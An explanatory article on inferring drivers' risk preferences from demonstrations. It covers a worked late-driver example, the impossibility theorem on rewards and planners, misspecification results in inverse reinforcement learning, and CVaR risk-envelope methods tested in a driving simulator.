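# Inferring risk preferences from reckless or inconsistent demonstrators

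## Why a risky action can have several causes

In learning from demonstrations, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act from records of people acting, such as logged car journeys, videos of operations, or recordings of a worker guiding a robot arm by hand. These people are called demonstrators. Some methods copy what the demonstrators did in each situation. Others try to work out what the demonstrators wanted and then look for good ways to achieve it, which helps when the system meets a road or a patient unlike any in the records.

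Demonstrators have preferences about how to balance danger against gain. A system that drives or performs surgery must decide how much danger is worth accepting for a quicker trip or a shorter operation. It could learn this from people, who make such decisions daily, but people also take risks they would never knowingly accept, because they misjudge the danger, slip or get tired. They take other risks knowingly, to save themselves trouble. All of these can look like the same action in a recording.

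### Rewards, choices and noise

A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is to the demonstrator. A cost function is the same with the sign reversed. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward, such as 1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing it, and searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour, which is useful because for many tasks nobody can write the reward down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

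To infer rewards from actions, a method needs an account of how rewards lead to actions, including any biases and limits the person has. This account is called the planner. The standard planner assumes that the demonstrator works out the average reward each option will bring and prefers the option with the highest average. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, call this the prevalent assumption in the field and point out that it implies people are risk neutral. Risk attitude is how a person trades the average outcome against the spread of outcomes or the worst cases, and a risk-neutral person considers only the average. Many applications also assume that the demonstrator's beliefs match the true probabilities. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption.

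Real people do not pick the best option every time, so most methods add noise. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a consistency parameter, beta (β):

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)),

where V is the average reward that follows from an option and the sum runs over all the options b. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss (or a fair die, with more options). As β grows, the demonstrator comes closer to always taking the best one.

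Rawat and Rust explain that this formula can be read in two different ways. Early Bayesian versions of IRL treat the randomness as error. Econometricians, who arrived at the same formula independently, assume that the person chooses without error, for reasons the observer cannot see. The formula fits a driver who speeds on some evenings and not others, whether the driver is erratic or sped because a sick child was in the back seat.

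### The late driver

Suppose a driver is running late. Speeding saves 10 minutes with probability 0.99 and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. Driving normally is the baseline, with a value of 0. A crash costs the equivalent of 2,000 minutes, everything counted. The average value of speeding is then

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 9.9 − 20 = −10.1 minutes.

A risk-neutral driver who knows these odds, pays the whole cost and makes no errors will keep to the limit. This driver speeds. Any of the following would explain it:

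- (a) The driver minds a crash less than the example supposes. The break-even point is 990 minutes, and at any lower figure speeding pays on average.
- (b) The driver minds the crash at the full 2,000 minutes but believes that its probability is 0.001. Speeding then looks worth 9.99 − 2 = +7.99.
- (c) The driver has the odds right but bears only a tenth of the cost, 200 minutes, and other people bear the rest. To the driver, speeding is worth 9.9 − 2 = +7.9.
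- (d) The driver has the values and the odds right, bears everything, and chooses noisily. At β = 0.05 the formula gives a 38% chance of speeding.

Standard IRL can represent only (a) and (d). If the true cause is (b) or (c), the method will still infer a reward function, and that function will put only a small penalty on crashing.

More data can separate some of these explanations. If β is 0.05 for everyone, a driver with the false belief in (b) speeds on about 60% of late trips, against 38% for the driver in (d), so observing a driver speed on ten out of ten late trips favours the false belief by about 100 to 1. Those ten trips do almost nothing to separate (b) from (c), because values of +7.99 and +7.9 predict nearly the same rate of speeding, and the odds between them move only from even to about 1.02 to 1. A slightly different believed probability would make the two predictions identical.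 More generally, by an impossibility theorem, even unlimited records of behaviour cannot determine what a person values without assumptions about the planner.

Risk attitude complicates (a) further. A driver might consider a crash as bad as losing 900 minutes, so that speeding gains 0.9 minutes on average, but judge each option by the average of its worst tenth of cases. For speeding, that tenth consists of the 1% of trips that crash and 9% that go well, with an average loss of 81 minutes, so this driver keeps to the limit. An observer who assumes risk neutrality wrongly concludes that the driver considers a crash worse than losing 990 minutes. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same error in robots that learn from people's stated choices between risky options, where the learned reward mixes up what people value with how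 they weigh uncertainty. An observer can also make the opposite error and mistake a driver who dreads crashes but enjoys a gamble for one who is indifferent to crashes.

### Six causes

Risk attitude is the cause that preference-learning systems are usually designed to infer. The other causes can make behaviour misleading evidence of it.

Misjudged danger means acting on a wrong idea of how likely or how bad an outcome is, as in (b). *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes workers who put all their retirement savings into their own employer's stock, which looks like an appetite for risk. In surveys, however, workers on average rate that stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so at least some of them probably think they are playing safe. Drivers may similarly misjudge their own skill. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026)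 reports a survey of 2,699 US drivers in which 61% rated themselves as more skilful than others and 4% as less skilful. Those who rated their skill more highly were also more likely to report driving 15 mph over a freeway limit.

A random error is an action that the person did not intend. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides such errors into slips, like pressing the wrong button, and lapses, like forgetting a step, and notes that they are common in practised routines that no longer need concentration. The noise in the Boltzmann formula models these errors only crudely, because real errors have patterns. HSE lists distraction, time pressure and workload among the factors that make them more likely.

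Fatigue is one such pattern, and it deserves separate treatment because it changes over a shift or a journey. One way to model it is to lower β as the driver tires. At β = 0.5 the late driver speeds on fewer than 1% of trips and at β = 0.05 on 38%, with no change in what the driver wants. The decision to drive while tired is different, since a person can make it knowing the danger. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 95% of drivers called drowsy driving very or extremely dangerous, and 20% had done it in the past 30 days. At least 15% of all drivers therefore both held that view and did it anyway, so misjudging the danger in general cannot be the main explanation, though many may have thought that they personally would cope. The survey totals don't establish any such overlap for speeding. Some 48% rated driving 15 mph over a freeway limit as very or extremely dangerous and 48% had done it, so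 the two groups could be entirely different people.

Corner-cutting is knowingly skipping a safety step to save time or effort. It is one kind of what HSE calls violations, which are deliberate departures from a procedure. HSE stresses that violations are rarely malicious and usually come from wanting to get the job done efficiently. Corner-cutting is especially tempting when somebody else bears the loss, as in (c). Other people often bear the losses from road crashes. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, put the cost of American crashes in 2019 at $340 billion and estimated that people not directly involved paid roughly three-quarters of it, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and congestion. The driver in (c) is a more extreme case, bearing only a tenth of the loss, and insurance cannot transfer an injury such as a broken leg to other people.

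A demonstrator who lacks skill does not know the safe way to act or cannot carry it out. If a novice's true chance of crashing is 0.03, speeding is worth 9.7 − 60 = −50.3, far worse than for the average driver, but the novice's decision to speed looks the same in the log. HSE warns that people often mistake the errors of badly trained workers for deliberate violations.

The distinction between these causes is less firm than their definitions suggest. Traffic researchers commonly use the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire to separate errors from violations. *Over-speeding trend across self-reported driving aberrant behaviors* links mistakes to a driver's skill and violations to style and motive. But the idea that different psychological mechanisms produce errors and violations began as a hypothesis. According to *Network models of driver behavior*, the original study was careful to present it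 as one, but later papers have commonly cited that study as proof.

Drivers also give mixed reasons for speeding. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues ran focus groups with 58 US drivers and then surveyed more than 16,000. The reasons people gave included saving time, keeping up with traffic, showing skill and relieving boredom. In the survey, 49% agreed that driving with the flow of traffic is safer for them than obeying the limit. They may be misjudging the danger, making an excuse or, on some roads, judging correctly. Slowing down is about as hard to interpret. According to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details ‘Growing Acceptance’ of Speeding*, the top reason drivers gave for it was avoiding a ticket (79%), ahead of avoiding a crash (72%). A system that assumes every driver who brakes has a strong fear of crashing will sometimes be wrong, because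 some drivers brake to avoid a ticket.

### What the inference is for

How much these distinctions matter depends on what the system will do with its answer.

One possible aim is to predict the person's behavior, as when a self-driving car must predict whether the late driver will speed. For this aim, (b) and (c) give the same prediction until the driver's information or incentives change. If both drivers learn the true odds, the value of speeding drops from +7.99 to −10.1 for the driver in (b) but stays the same for the driver in (c), who already knew them. If both drivers instead bear half the loss from a crash, the value of speeding falls to −0.1 for the driver in (c), just enough to change the decision. The driver in (b), who previously bore the whole loss, has even more reason to speed.

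Another aim is to serve the person by doing what they would endorse if they had the facts and time to reflect. Beshears and colleagues call the tastes that explain a person's choices revealed preferences, and the person's actual interests normative preferences. The two can differ widely. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what this person values. If the late driver's car took over the driving, it should speed for the driver in (a) but keep to the limit for the driver in (b), who would be appalled to learn the real odds. It should also keep to the limit for the driver in (d), who never wanted to speed. The car might identify which driver it has through tests such as asking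 about the odds directly, but these need more than a log of past trips.

The remaining aim is to serve the other people who bear the risk. Even a perfect account of the demonstrator can be a poor guide to doing that. The driver in (c) is well informed, consistent, and would endorse speeding on reflection. On each late trip, this driver gains 7.9 minutes on average and other people lose 18. Speeding looks worthwhile to the driver, who bears only a tenth of the harm from a crash. A car that learned this driver's preferences faithfully would keep imposing that loss on others. Similarly, in medicine, the surgeon decides how carefully to check before cutting, but the patient bears nearly all of the physical risk.

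## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even a complete record of a person's behaviour does not determine what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair, (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule giving the person's action in every situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows. They assume that the observer already knows this policy exactly, so watching for longer would add nothing.

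Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. For example, a reward function that strongly favours crashing exactly fits a driver who always keeps to the speed limit, provided the planner ignores its reward function and always returns "keep to the limit". The same construction works for every other policy and reward function.

Behaviour can still rule out a particular planner, though the other planners remain possible. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes 100 simulated drives by a driver with limited attention. The researchers fitted rewards, choice noise and discounting to these drives on the usual assumption of unlimited attention, but even the best fit failed to capture the behaviour.

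### Three absurd drivers

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy. Suppose the late driver's policy is to speed when late and keep to the limit otherwise. The pairs are then:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The driver wants nothing. The planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for each observed action.** The driver earns 1 for speeding when late, 1 for keeping to the limit when on time and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account the driver never makes a mistake.
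- **The double negative of the greedy pair.** The driver loses 1 for each of those same actions and always takes the worst action available. On this account the driver does everything wrong.

The three pairs predict identical driving, but a car that took over and pursued the inferred reward would behave differently under each. With the zero reward, driving into a wall would score the same as staying on the road. With the greedy pair's reward, the car would speed on every late trip, as the driver did. With the double negative's reward, it would keep to the limit when the driver was late and speed when there was plenty of time.

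Reversing both the rewards and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged when the original explanation is sensible. The late driver with the false belief hates crashes, but speeding looks worth +7.99 minutes. If the sign of every reward is reversed, speeding looks worth −7.99, and a planner that picks the option with the lowest value still speeds. A car that learned the reversed rewards and pursued them competently would try to crash.

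If a machine has to act without knowing which pair is right, we can measure how badly it does by its regret, the gap between the reward its policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. This is because a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R always add up to the gap in reward between the best and worst policies for R, so they cannot both be less than half of that gap. On a late trip, for example, speeding and keeping to the limit differ by 10.1 minutes. A car that speeds half of the time has a regret of 5.05 minutes under the driver's real rewards and 5.05 under their negatives. The driving record fits both, and any other mixture does worse under one of them.

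### What more environments can and cannot do

IRL researchers have long known about a milder ambiguity that remains even when the observer has the right planner. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which option is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential". A potential assigns each state a number, which the person gains on entering and loses on leaving. If a driver gained 5 minutes' worth of reward for joining a motorway and lost the same amount for leaving it, no decision would change (ignoring discounting).

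Observing people in varied conditions reduces this kind of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing this for one standard noisy planner. Rawat and Rust describe a further proof that, if actions have sufficiently different consequences across the observed environments, the inferred rewards will carry over to new environments even when the data do not determine the rewards uniquely.

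Suppose the late driver speeds on dry roads, where the chance of a crash is 0.005, and keeps to the limit on wet roads, where it is 0.01. If the driver knows the odds, is risk neutral and makes no errors, a crash must be as bad for them as losing between 990 and 1,990 minutes. Observing the driver in ice, fog and light drizzle would narrow the range. But if the driver believes that crashes are always ten times rarer than they are, the same behaviour implies a range of 9,990 to 19,990 minutes. The two explanations predict the same behaviour at every level of danger, even if the driver chooses noisily, so observations in more kinds of weather cannot separate them. Such observations also cannot rule out the three absurd pairs, because the policy those pairs reproduce already covers every kind of weather.

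### Preferring the simplest explanation

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not rescue the inference. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits a person yields the person's policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
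2. Each absurd pair needs little more than a program for the policy and a few extra lines. So the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit.
3. A sensible pair contains more information, because it also implies which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is.
4. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes only a few symbols. So even if a sensible pair won, its negative would be about as simple.

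Step 3 is the weak one, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this bias is for chocolate and for wine. They also note that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, so a sensible pair contains information about the person judging as well as the person being judged.

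None of this proves that the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program for the policy. The shortest way to write a list of every eclipse for the next thousand years may be a set of laws and starting positions. Similarly, if people act by pursuing goals through a fixed set of biases, the sensible pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to specify their behaviour, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer.

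"Slightly" also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the absurd pairs add at most a constant, c, to a program's length. They don't give c a value, only asking for one "we feel is intuitively low enough". A NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that a similar constant could be large and asked for an upper limit, but still expected the central claim to hold. The size of the constant matters because the usual simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so a gap of 20 bits would favour the shorter explanation by about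 a million to one.

These objections weaken the fourth step least. Engineers often describe a driver's goals as costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, and minimising a cost is exactly the double negative of maximising a reward. Both descriptions are natural, and which is shorter depends on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding a minimum or a maximum, so length is a poor basis for deciding whether somebody wants to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

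### How much a modest assumption buys

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly reasonable behaviour. Evidence other than behaviour might also help. In their example, a poker player calls a bet either to win money or to lose it to an opponent she wants to flatter, and how she reached the decision would show which.

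Hardly anyone would dispute that drivers would rather not crash, and assuming this rules out every absurd explanation above for the late driver. But it doesn't distinguish a driver who underestimates the danger from one who leaves other people to bear most of the harm, because both would rather not crash. Telling them apart requires an assumption about what drivers believe or whom they care about, and assumptions of that kind are much less safe. The theorem shows that some assumption is necessary, but most of the practical difficulty lies in choosing between sensible explanations.

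### Learning the biases from data

Researchers usually pick the planner themselves, either a standard one or one with a particular bias built in. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn it instead. Their demonstrators were simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One agent planned optimally and five had biases:

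- two overvalued the near future, one of them foreseeing its own temptations and the other not;
- one looked only a few steps ahead;
- one was overconfident that moves would go as expected, and so ran risks;
- one was underconfident, and took long detours around danger.

Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

Shah and colleagues used a neural network to model the demonstrator's planning. To get around the impossibility theorem, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid, and they added one of two further assumptions. The first was that the rewards behind some demonstrations are known. They trained the network on 7,000 such demonstrations, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, with none of the rewards known. They started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted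 the network and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 demonstrations.

The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows their results averaged over the six demonstrators of each kind.

| Planner used for inference | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
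|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal | 96% | 48% |

Learning failed almost completely when it had neither known rewards nor an optimal start, as one would expect from the theorem. With either one, it did well on noisy demonstrators, but on the others it did no better than assuming they were optimal. The exact calculation beat every network, even though it ignored the biases that five of the six demonstrators had.

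The network scored lower because it planned poorly. For the optimal demonstrator, a network trained on the correct assumption scored 87.3%, while the exact calculation scored 98.1%. This 11-point gap is unrelated to bias, and Shah and colleagues conclude that such losses are much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. When noise was added to the optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation's score fell to 8.7%, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 91.4%.

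The scoring may also make methods that assume optimality look better than they are. Shah and colleagues suspect that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, so a machine can score well by going there and staying. A method could do this and still be quite wrong about how bad the penalty squares are, which matters most for inferring risk attitude.

Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does not require demonstrators to be close to optimal, but it must still learn from data how behaviour relates to reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows the demonstrator's policy to change with practice, whereas most earlier methods treat it as fixed.

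### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No planner that a researcher assumes or a network learns will match a real person exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches the standard planners tolerate, given unlimited data. The assumption that the demonstrator is optimal tolerates none. But the Boltzmann assumption yields a reward function with the correct optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

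A driver whose β falls with tiredness still meets that condition, and so does the noisy late driver, who speeds on 38% of late trips. The driver with the false belief speeds on about 60% of late trips and does not meet it. Recovering the correct ranking of all policies is more demanding, because the only harmless mistake is then a wrong value of β.

In those results, an inferred reward function is either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that if behaviour varies continuously with reward, as it does under the Boltzmann planner, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour can produce an error in the inferred reward function arbitrarily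 close to 1.

This can happen when two options are nearly tied. At β = 0.05, a driver who considers a crash as bad as losing 980 minutes speeds on 50.1% of late trips, and one who considers it as bad as losing 1,000 minutes speeds on 49.9%. A tiny flaw in the assumed planner could lead us to mistake one driver for the other, although they rank speeding and keeping to the limit in opposite orders. The mistake hardly matters here, since the wrong choice loses a tenth of a minute on average. The scale ignores how much is at stake, and Skalse and Abate accept that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

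Mistakes about the odds can be more serious. Skalse and Abate also proved that if the assumed probabilities of what follows each action are even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible on the same scale. The same holds for any error in the assumed discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts.

Suppose an observer assumes that speeding ends in a crash with probability 0.01, but the driver acts on the true probability, 0.011. If we add 1 minute of reward to every safe trip at speed and subtract 99 minutes from every crash, the average reward for speeding stays the same under the observer's assumption, so the observer cannot detect the change. Under the true probability, the change lowers that average by 0.1 minutes. The observer also could not detect a change 10,000 times as large, which would lower the true average by 1,000 minutes.

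The proof assumes that reward functions can vary this freely. If the observer already knows that speeding saves 10 minutes when there is no crash, and only the penalty for a crash is unknown, a 10% error in the odds produces roughly a 10% error in that penalty. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restricted set still includes the true one.

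Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they too prove a worst case. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, any set of demonstrations could come from a demonstrator who almost matches the assumed planner, yet the inferred reward could be badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This demonstrator departs from the assumed planner at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

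Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must never become more attractive again. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the assumed policy diverges from the real one, and c, which has nothing to do with the constant for programming languages, expresses how strongly the condition holds. Improving the model of the person therefore tightens the limit on the error.

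However, the limit can be very loose. When the demonstrator has false beliefs about the odds, Hong and colleagues bound D by the size of the false belief times a factor that depends on the task. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that factor is 100,000. Skalse and Abate add that nobody has shown when the condition should hold, and that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack.

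The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In simulations, Hong and colleagues gave demonstrators false beliefs about the effects of their actions, or made them short-sighted, and small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers moved the assumed planner step by step from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these players, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. The result is good evidence that a better model of people helps to locate their goal, but the experiment did not try to infer how much they minded crashing.

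Even a rough model of the right bias may help. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations, including one of driving, in which wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator badly harmed inference. Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength often worked much better. In the example of the late driver with the false belief, an observer who saw enough trips in varied conditions and assumed accurate beliefs would infer that the driver considers a crash as bad as losing 191 minutes, when the true figure is 2,000. An observer who guessed that the driver underestimates the danger fivefold would infer 995.

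## Inferring a risk measure or utility curve from choices

Learning a risk attitude from behaviour requires a planner whose caution can be adjusted. Researchers have built such planners in two main ways. One changes the probabilities, so that a cautious person acts as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are. The other changes how outcomes are valued, so that a cautious person values each extra pound less than the one before. Either can explain why someone refuses a gamble that is good on average. Both assume that the demonstrator applies the risk attitude consistently, so an observer using them may mistake a careless choice for a considered one.

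### Scoring a risk by its worst odds

Singh and colleagues alter the probabilities. They assume that the demonstrator scores each uncertain cost with a coherent risk measure, which is any scoring rule ρ that obeys four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if a cost Z never exceeds another cost Z′, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a sure cost a to every outcome adds a to the score, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
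- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every outcome by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number, so doubling the stakes doubles the score.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so holding two risks together is never worse than the sum of holding each alone. This rewards spreading one's bets.

The mean cost and the worst-case cost both satisfy all four axioms. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α lies between them and is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose a gamble costs 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 10. At level 0.2, the worst fifth of cases consists of the tenth that cost 100 and another tenth that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 50.

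A theorem by Artzner and colleagues shows that every coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z],

where P is a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope and E_q is the average under the distribution q. The person scores a cost by its average under the worst distribution in the envelope. For a risk-neutral person who knows the odds, the envelope contains only the true distribution, and for somebody who always plans for the worst it contains every distribution. For CVaR at 0.2 it contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than five times as likely as it really is. The chance of losing 100 can then be as high as 0.5, which gives the same score of 50.

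A wide envelope can mean that the person fears bad outcomes or that they are unsure of the odds. Singh and colleagues count this as an advantage, because people seem to dislike unknown odds. If a red ball wins $10, most people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix, and they still would if black wins instead. No single belief about the unknown urn explains both preferences. An envelope containing every possible mix does, because the person then judges each bet by its worst mix, which has no balls of the winning color.

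The double meaning is a problem for an observer who wants to know the person's attitude to risk. The score of the gamble above is 100 times the highest probability of losing in the envelope. If someone would rather pay 30 for certain than take the gamble, at least one distribution in their envelope must put the probability of losing at 0.3 or higher. A person who knows the odds and uses CVaR at 0.2 would choose this way, and so would a risk-neutral person who wrongly believes the chance of losing is 0.4.

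If somebody prefers a 0.1 chance of losing 100 to a sure cost of 5, every distribution in their envelope must give the loss a probability of at most 0.05, half its true probability. The model therefore represents recklessness as optimism about the odds, and it cannot represent a taste for gambling. Somebody who enjoys gambling might prefer losing 100 if a coin lands heads to a sure cost of 45, and make the same choice when the loss is on tails. Every distribution in the envelope would then have to give both heads and tails a probability of at most 0.45, which is impossible because the two must sum to 1. An observer who saw both choices would know that the model was wrong, but either choice alone would look like optimism.

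The late driver's choice to speed also looks like optimism. For speeding to seem worthwhile, every distribution in the envelope must assign a crash a probability of at most about 0.005, half the true figure. This explanation fits the driver with the false belief, but not the one who leaves other people to bear most of the harm or the one who chose noisily.

### How each choice narrows the envelope

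We can learn more from a choice along a continuous scale than from a choice between two options. Suppose a driver decides how much extra gap, u metres, to leave behind another car. The ideal is 10 metres if the car ahead brakes and 0 if it doesn't. The cost is the squared difference from the ideal, which is (10 − u)² with braking and u² without. A risk-neutral driver who puts the chance of braking at q leaves 10q metres, and the driver we observe leaves 3 metres.

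In the simplest version of Singh and colleagues' method, the observer knows the costs but not the envelope. The algorithm starts with every possible distribution and takes three steps for each observed choice:

1. It finds the distributions under which the choice would have been the best on average. Here, only q = 0.3 qualifies.
2. Among these, it uses linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, to find the highest average cost of the choice. Here that is 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 9 = 21.
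3. It discards every distribution under which the choice costs more than that on average. Here, these are all the values of q above 0.3.

The third step is justified because a driver whose envelope included a 0.4 chance of braking would have prepared for it and left 4 metres. The observer can't infer the lower end of the envelope from this choice. A driver who considers any chance from 0.1 to 0.3 possible also leaves 3 metres, since braking is the more harmful outcome. To find the lower end, the observer needs a situation in which the car ahead does more harm by not braking.

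Singh and colleagues prove that, given infinitely many choices covering the full range of situations, the surviving distributions predict the person's choices exactly. The proof requires the cost to curve upwards as the action varies, as the squared miss does. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, about 20 choices brought the surviving set close to the true envelope.

The simulated demonstrators made no mistakes, but a real driver might aim to leave 3 metres, misjudge the pedal and leave 1. The algorithm would then discard every chance of braking above 0.1 and never restore those values, even if the driver left 3 metres on the next hundred occasions. Leaving 4 metres by mistake would not have this effect, because the algorithm would discard the values above 0.4, which the other choices rule out anyway. In this example, the driver's most reckless action determines the upper end of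 the envelope, even if it was a mistake.

The observer often does not know the costs either. In that case, Singh and colleagues treat the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and speed, and infer the weights along with the envelope. Choices then depend on products of a probability and a weight, so the algorithm rules out combinations of these products and then approximately separates the probabilities from the weights. With 200 simulated choices, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones. But choices in some situations provide little evidence. For example, an observer can barely tell from the late driver's choices whether the driver has a false belief about the odds or bears a smaller share of the cost.

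### Tasks with several steps

Driving involves a series of connected decisions. In Singh and colleagues' multi-step model, a random event occurs at regular intervals, and the driver prepares before it and reacts after it. The driver scores the whole plan by nesting one risk measure inside another, as in ρ(cost of this stage + ρ(cost of the next stage)). Cutting the envelope exactly is no longer practical, because the observer sees only the driver's reaction to the event that occurred, not the reactions planned for the other possible events.

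They therefore switch to maximum likelihood. They fix the directions of the envelope's faces but let each face slide in or out. For any position of the faces and any set of cost weights, they compute a risk-adjusted cost τ for each manoeuvre and assume that the driver chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with −τ in place of the average reward. An algorithm then adjusts the face positions and weights to make the recorded driving as probable as it can.

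Allowing for noise makes this version much less sensitive to occasional mistakes. A slip lowers the probability of the record a little, and a hundred ordinary choices can outweigh it. However, Singh and colleagues give up the guarantees that the result contains the true envelope and that the predictions converge. The formula also allows only for errors that scatter around the best choice. A driver who always brakes late because of slow reactions departs from it in the same direction every time, and the fit may represent this as a relaxed view of the danger. The fit keeps β fixed, so if a driver is more erratic than β allows, the extra error may distort the envelope and the weights.

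### Ten drivers in a simulator

Singh and colleagues tested the multi-step version on ten people, who drove using a steering wheel and pedals. Each had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the erratic car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each drove for about a minute to train the model and another minute to test it.

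The baseline was a risk-neutral model that used the same features and the same kind of noise, and averaged over the true probabilities. Compared with this baseline, allowing for risk attitude reduced the error in predicting following distance for all ten people, by 2.6% to 22.0% (about 11% on average). It reduced the error in predicting forward speed for nine of the ten.

The largest gain came from a participant who stayed about six car lengths back, whose inferred envelope had a chance of braking between roughly 0.5 and 0.85. The risk-sensitive model sometimes did worse than the risk-neutral one, mostly by predicting braking too early, but only when the cars were five or six lengths apart. When they were close, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that the participant would brake, while the risk-neutral model's most likely predictions had the cars moving even closer. The method inferred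 that another participant, who stayed about three lengths back, was close to risk neutral, and the two models did about equally well for this person.

These results are good evidence that, given very little data, the method predicts cautious drivers better than the standard one does, but weaker evidence that it measures caution. Participants had to estimate the odds from about 40 manoeuvres during the training minute, whereas the risk-neutral model was given the true odds. Somebody who overestimated how often the car would brake would also have left a long gap, and the fitted envelope would have shifted to match. A fairer comparison would have been a risk-neutral driver who has mistaken beliefs, whose envelope is a single, incorrect distribution.

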